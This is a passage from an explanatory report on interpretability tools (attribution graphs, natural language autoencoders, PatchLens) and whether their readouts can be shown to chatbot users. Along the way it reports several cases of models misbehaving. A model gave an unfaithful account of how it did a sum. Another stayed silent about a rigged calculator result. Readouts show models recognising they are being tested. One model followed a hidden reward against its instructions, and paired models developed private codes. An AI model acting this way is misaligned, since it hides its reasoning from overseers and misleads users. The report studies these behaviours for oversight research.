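| Can it run in a product? | Yes, within seconds, if the company has indexed all its training data. | It already does, but no single error rate covers the different assistants. | Yes, for a company that runs the model, at the cost of a few dozen extra runs. |

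Citations are closer to ready for deployment than anything else examined so far. Companies still need to measure and publish how often the cited page fails to support the claim. They could also print the relevant sentence from the page next to each claim, so readers can compare the two without opening the link. ContextCite could run in the background and warn readers when the sentence that most influenced the answer isn't on the page the assistant cites.

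## Plain-language descriptions of a model's internal computation

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the computation and found two parallel paths. One roughly estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5.

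Claude described a correct way to add, which an arithmetic textbook would support, but its explanation was unfaithful because it had used a different method. Lindsey and colleagues discovered this with a diagram that only specialists can read. A newer technique turns activations into English sentences, which an end user could read without training but might believe too easily.

### How researchers traced the addition

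The diagram is called an attribution graph. It shows which features inside a model influenced which others on the way to an answer. Researchers build one in four steps:

1. They train a replacement for part of the network. It imitates the original's calculations but, like a sparse autoencoder, uses only a few features at a time, which people can inspect and label.
2. They run a prompt and record which features are active.
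3. They draw an arrow between connected features. Its strength is the activity of the first feature times the weight of its connection to the second. They then drop weak arrows and group features with similar meanings.
4. They alter some features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

Without the last step, the graph is only a hypothesis. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, illustrate this with a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before Claude answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and substituted one for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

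The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic, a person needed a few hours to understand the graph even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the graph captured only a fraction of the model's computation. The replacement model gave the same output as the original only about half the time.

Those figures date from March 2025. Two months later, Anthropic (2025) released software for making the graphs from open models and a website where anyone can explore them. Researchers still use the graphs, partly to check the findings of the newer technique, whose output is much quicker to read.

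### From activations to English and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the technique in May. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses three copies of the same language model:

1. The first copy, the target, reads a text as usual. The software records its activations at one token in one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through the network.
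2. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives these activations in place of a word in a fixed prompt. It writes four or five short passages describing them.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the activations.

Training compares the rebuilt activations ĥ with the originals *h*:

rebuilding error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error and rewards the verbalizer for passages that lead to a small one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

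fraction explained = 1 − (average rebuilding error ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

If the activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the average reconstruction error is 0.15, the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the passages and always produced the mean would score 0.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. For each summary, Opus read the text up to a certain word and listed what a language model would probably use to predict the next word. This first stage achieves a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4. The second stage rewards accurate rebuilding but penalizes departures from the earlier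 writing style, and it raises the fraction to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the passages explanations. "Readout" is a safer word, because researchers disagree about whether they explain anything.

### What the readouts revealed

Some of the best evidence comes from a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The readout at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the readout to fit "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", although the change worked cleanly only about half the time.

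Readouts also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the readouts mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka and long before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. A dashboard like TalkTuner could reveal a similar guess about a user's native language, but only if its developers had thought to train a probe for it.

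In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The readouts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this.

Most of the other results concern safety testing. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that readouts referred to being tested on 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In an auditing exercise, an AI agent had to discover why a deliberately mistrained model behaved oddly. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one. This is a large improvement, but the agent still failed in most attempts, even though it could question the model and read any number of activations. An end user who sees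 one readout has far less information.

Readouts also contain many false statements. One readout for the couplet contained a supposed quotation, "Wearing my white jacket", that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Another, for a text about Korean historical records, included the name of a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the readouts of neighboring tokens. More training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false statements.

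### Identifying an activation without explaining it

False quotations are easy to catch by looking at the prompt. Šekrst and Geld are more concerned about statements that nobody can check this way. They imagine a readout with two statements: that the activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first statement may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, replacing the second with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the score.

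They compare this to a police lineup. A witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out, but that doesn't confirm her account of what he did that night.

Other results support their distinction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back was working, "not that the descriptions are good". Linear probes were better than his method at classifying the same activations.

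The verbalizer and reconstructor may also give words meanings that readers don't. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested pairs of them in an artificial setting with known right answers, and the pairs consistently developed private codes in which the reconstructor relied on false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing readouts, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and the score fell only slightly. This makes a code based on exact wording or order unlikely. But if "a king is mentioned" has come to stand for formal historical prose, the French translation will still mention a king, so the test could miss such a code.

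Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted statements from readouts one at a time. Deleting true statements increased the error in rebuilding the activation more than deleting false ones, and deleting a false statement on a related subject increased it more than deleting an irrelevant one. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstructor responds to how close a statement is to the activation rather than whether it is true, and true statements are usually closer. All the deleted statements were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any statement about what the model was doing.

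The strongest reply is that editing the readouts can change the model's behavior. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the readouts and altered the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but point out that the evidence comes from altering the activations, not from the rebuilding score, which would have been just as high for any wording that led to the same activations.

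Šekrst and Geld are right about the score, but the experiment also shows that an NLA makes its own claims easier to test. A researcher can edit a sentence and use the reconstructor to find what to change in the model, a test Šekrst and Geld themselves recommend. This test is harder to apply to a claim such as "the model believes it is being tested". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that references to testing tended to appear less often in readouts when the prompts were more realistic, but this would also happen if the activation only encoded that a prompt looked artificial.

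| What a reader might conclude from a low rebuilding error | Is this justified? |
|---|---|
| The readout contains much of the information in the activation | Yes, for this reconstructor, though a score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained |
| The words mean to the reconstructor what they mean to a person | Only in part, because paraphrasing tests can miss some private codes |
| Each statement in the readout is true | No |
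| The activation affected the answer in the way described | No. Someone has to alter the activation and see what happens |

### Do readouts only paraphrase the prompt?

A readout could be true and still tell the user nothing new. If the tenant asks about her deposit and the readout begins "question about a rental dispute, cautious legal answer expected", anyone who had read her question could have written it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) raised this problem for earlier methods of putting activations into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with access to the full prompt would probably do well on all five of their tests of how informative readouts are. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

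Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide the best evidence that readouts can do more than paraphrase. (Mossing also worked on the original paper.) They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, three kinds of text:

- blog posts, from which it had to judge which of three age groups the author belonged to
- extracts from books written between 1700 and 1920, which it had to assign to one of three periods
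- English essays by speakers of nine other languages, whose native language it had to identify

Qwen answered 32 different wordings of each question, either from the document itself or from readouts of its own activations at four to eight random points in the document. With almost every wording, it was more accurate when it had only the readouts. Readouts that only repeated parts of the document would hardly have been more useful than the whole document, so the activations must have contained information about the writer that Qwen did not report when asked directly.

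This advantage may be much smaller in current assistants, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read the documents, which left less for readouts to add. As with a linear probe, finding the writer's age in the activations does not show that the model used it.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested readouts on activations that no prompt had produced. They took the activations for "king", subtracted those for "man" and added those for "woman", then asked the verbalizer to describe the result. If readouts follow the activations, this one should mention "queen". Across thousands of such combinations and four open models, 80% to 87% of readouts named the expected word, and almost none named the subtracted one. The verbalizer had no prompt to paraphrase, so it must have been responding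 to the activations. However, learning that an activation is about queens tells us little about why a model gave a particular answer.

The tenant would want to know what changed the answer she got, and readouts seem weakest at showing this. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a square next to the right option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, another model had to judge from a readout whether the square had misled it. The judgements became more accurate early in the NLA's training, but neither further training nor changes to the method improved them. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several techniques that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the conversation text alone for predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behavior. The tenant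 would learn more by asking her question again without stating her opinion.

### Laypeople with a research tool

Users might understand a model better if they could run such experiments themselves. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that lets people do this without writing code. The site shows a grid with a row for each token of a prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the word the model would be most likely to output if its computation stopped at that layer.

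Users can also move activations between prompts. Suppose a user enters two unfinished sentences, one that stops just before naming the Eiffel Tower's city and one that does the same for the Colosseum, then drags a cell from the first grid to the second. If she picks the right cell, the model completes the second sentence with "Paris" instead of "Rome". This shows that the answer depended on information in that activation, which a readout alone can't show.

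Before building the site, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy students with no background in machine learning research. To find out whether gender stereotypes appear inside a model, one student wrote the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final answer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The result was interesting, but the student was unsure how to draw a firm conclusion from it. Researchers would repeat the experiment with many prompts, but the students found it hard to plan experiments like this.

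The main study compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular teaching site, among 61 people without expertise in the field. PatchLens users reported less mental effort, and 21 of 32 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 Transformer Explainer users. Laypeople can therefore operate a research tool, and many want to try it on their own questions. The study was inconclusive on whether they learn more from it.

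PatchLens was designed for education and would do little to help the tenant. It works best when the answer is a single predictable word, but her answer about deposits is long. If she moved an activation and nothing changed, she couldn't tell whether she had learned something about the model, chosen a bad prompt or found a bug. She would also be studying an open model on a research server instead of the assistant that advised her.

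### What a company would have to show first

Anyone can try NLAs for several open models on a public website, and the readouts are already fluent enough to show users in a chat window. A company should have evidence on three points before it shows them to users.

The company needs separate error rates for statements about the prompt and statements about the model's processing. It can check the first kind against the text. The second kind is harder to check, and Šekrst and Geld suggest treating the error rate for the first kind as a minimum for the second. The company should also count omissions. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) points out that readouts can leave out information as well as invent plausible details, and a readout that omits the deciding factor would mislead the tenant even if every sentence were true.

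Bazzani and Mossing made the readouts substantially more accurate by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true statements about the text and penalized false ones. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the readouts became vague and full of hedges. The reward covers only what a judge can verify from the text, so it may not make statements about the model's processing any more accurate.

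A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads. If the answer the tenant receives is 300 tokens long, running the verbalizer on every token would produce about 150,000 tokens of descriptions. Running it on five tokens would produce about 2,500, still about eight times the length of the answer, and somebody would have to choose which five.

Averaging the activations over a longer stretch reduces the number of readouts. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version that can average over up to 256 tokens, so two readouts would cover the tenant's answer. This works well for information present throughout a passage. When Qwen invented a fact, for example, averaging over the invented passage made the readout more likely to reveal the invention. But averaging hides anything that appears at only one or two tokens.

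Training an NLA also takes a lot of computing power. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, the second stage of NLA training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. A company might not have to retrain its NLA after every small update, because Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that NLAs usually still worked on lightly modified versions of the model.

Users need protection from readouts that are fluent but wrong. Anthropic subtitled its announcement "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", but it warns further down that readouts can be wrong and that its researchers try to confirm what they find by other methods. Users reading the same output in a chat window would not have researchers to check it for them. Šekrst and Geld want explanations to separate the parts that identify an activation from claims about what it does, and to mark untested claims as hypotheses.

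A label may not be enough, because people often accept wrong answers that come with a good explanation. A safer product would test a claim before displaying it. If the readout of the tenant's conversation includes "simplifying the answer because the user seems poorly educated", the software could edit that statement, rebuild the activations from the edited text, add the resulting difference to the model's activations and generate the answer again. If the new answer is no more detailed, the claim is unconfirmed and the company should leave it out, though it may still be true because such edits often fail. Each test requires at least one more answer, which adds to the cost.

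The company would also need a trial with users. One group could see only the answers, and another could see the answers with real readouts. A third could see the answers with imitation readouts, written by a model that had read only the question and the answer. If people judge answers equally well with real and imitation readouts, the information from the activations isn't helping them.

### Verdict by the five tests

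| Test | Attribution graphs | NLA readouts |
|---|---|---|
| Is it faithful? | Largely, where researchers confirm the graph by altering the model. It covers only part of the computation. | Partly. Readouts follow the activations, but they contain false statements, and the rebuilding score doesn't test claims about what an activation does. |
| Can a layperson understand it? | No. Specialists needed hours for a short prompt. | The sentences are readable, but readers may take a guess for a fact. |
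| Does it improve the user's judgement? | Not shown. | Not shown. The experiments tested AI agents and other models, not end users. |
| Can the user act on it? | Hardly. She can explore graphs of open models but not of the assistant she uses. | To some extent. She can correct a wrong assumption about her and ask again, if the readout is right about it. |
| Can it run in a product? | No. | Only for a few selected tokens of an answer, at a high cost and with no known error rate for claims about the model's reasoning. |

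Neither technique is ready for end users. For now, NLAs are more useful to the people who build and test the models, who can read hundreds of readouts, look for recurring themes and check them by other means. Users can still benefit indirectly. For example, a user who asked a question in English and got an answer in Russian needed an engineer who could find and remove the faulty training data, and didn't need to read the model's activations herself.
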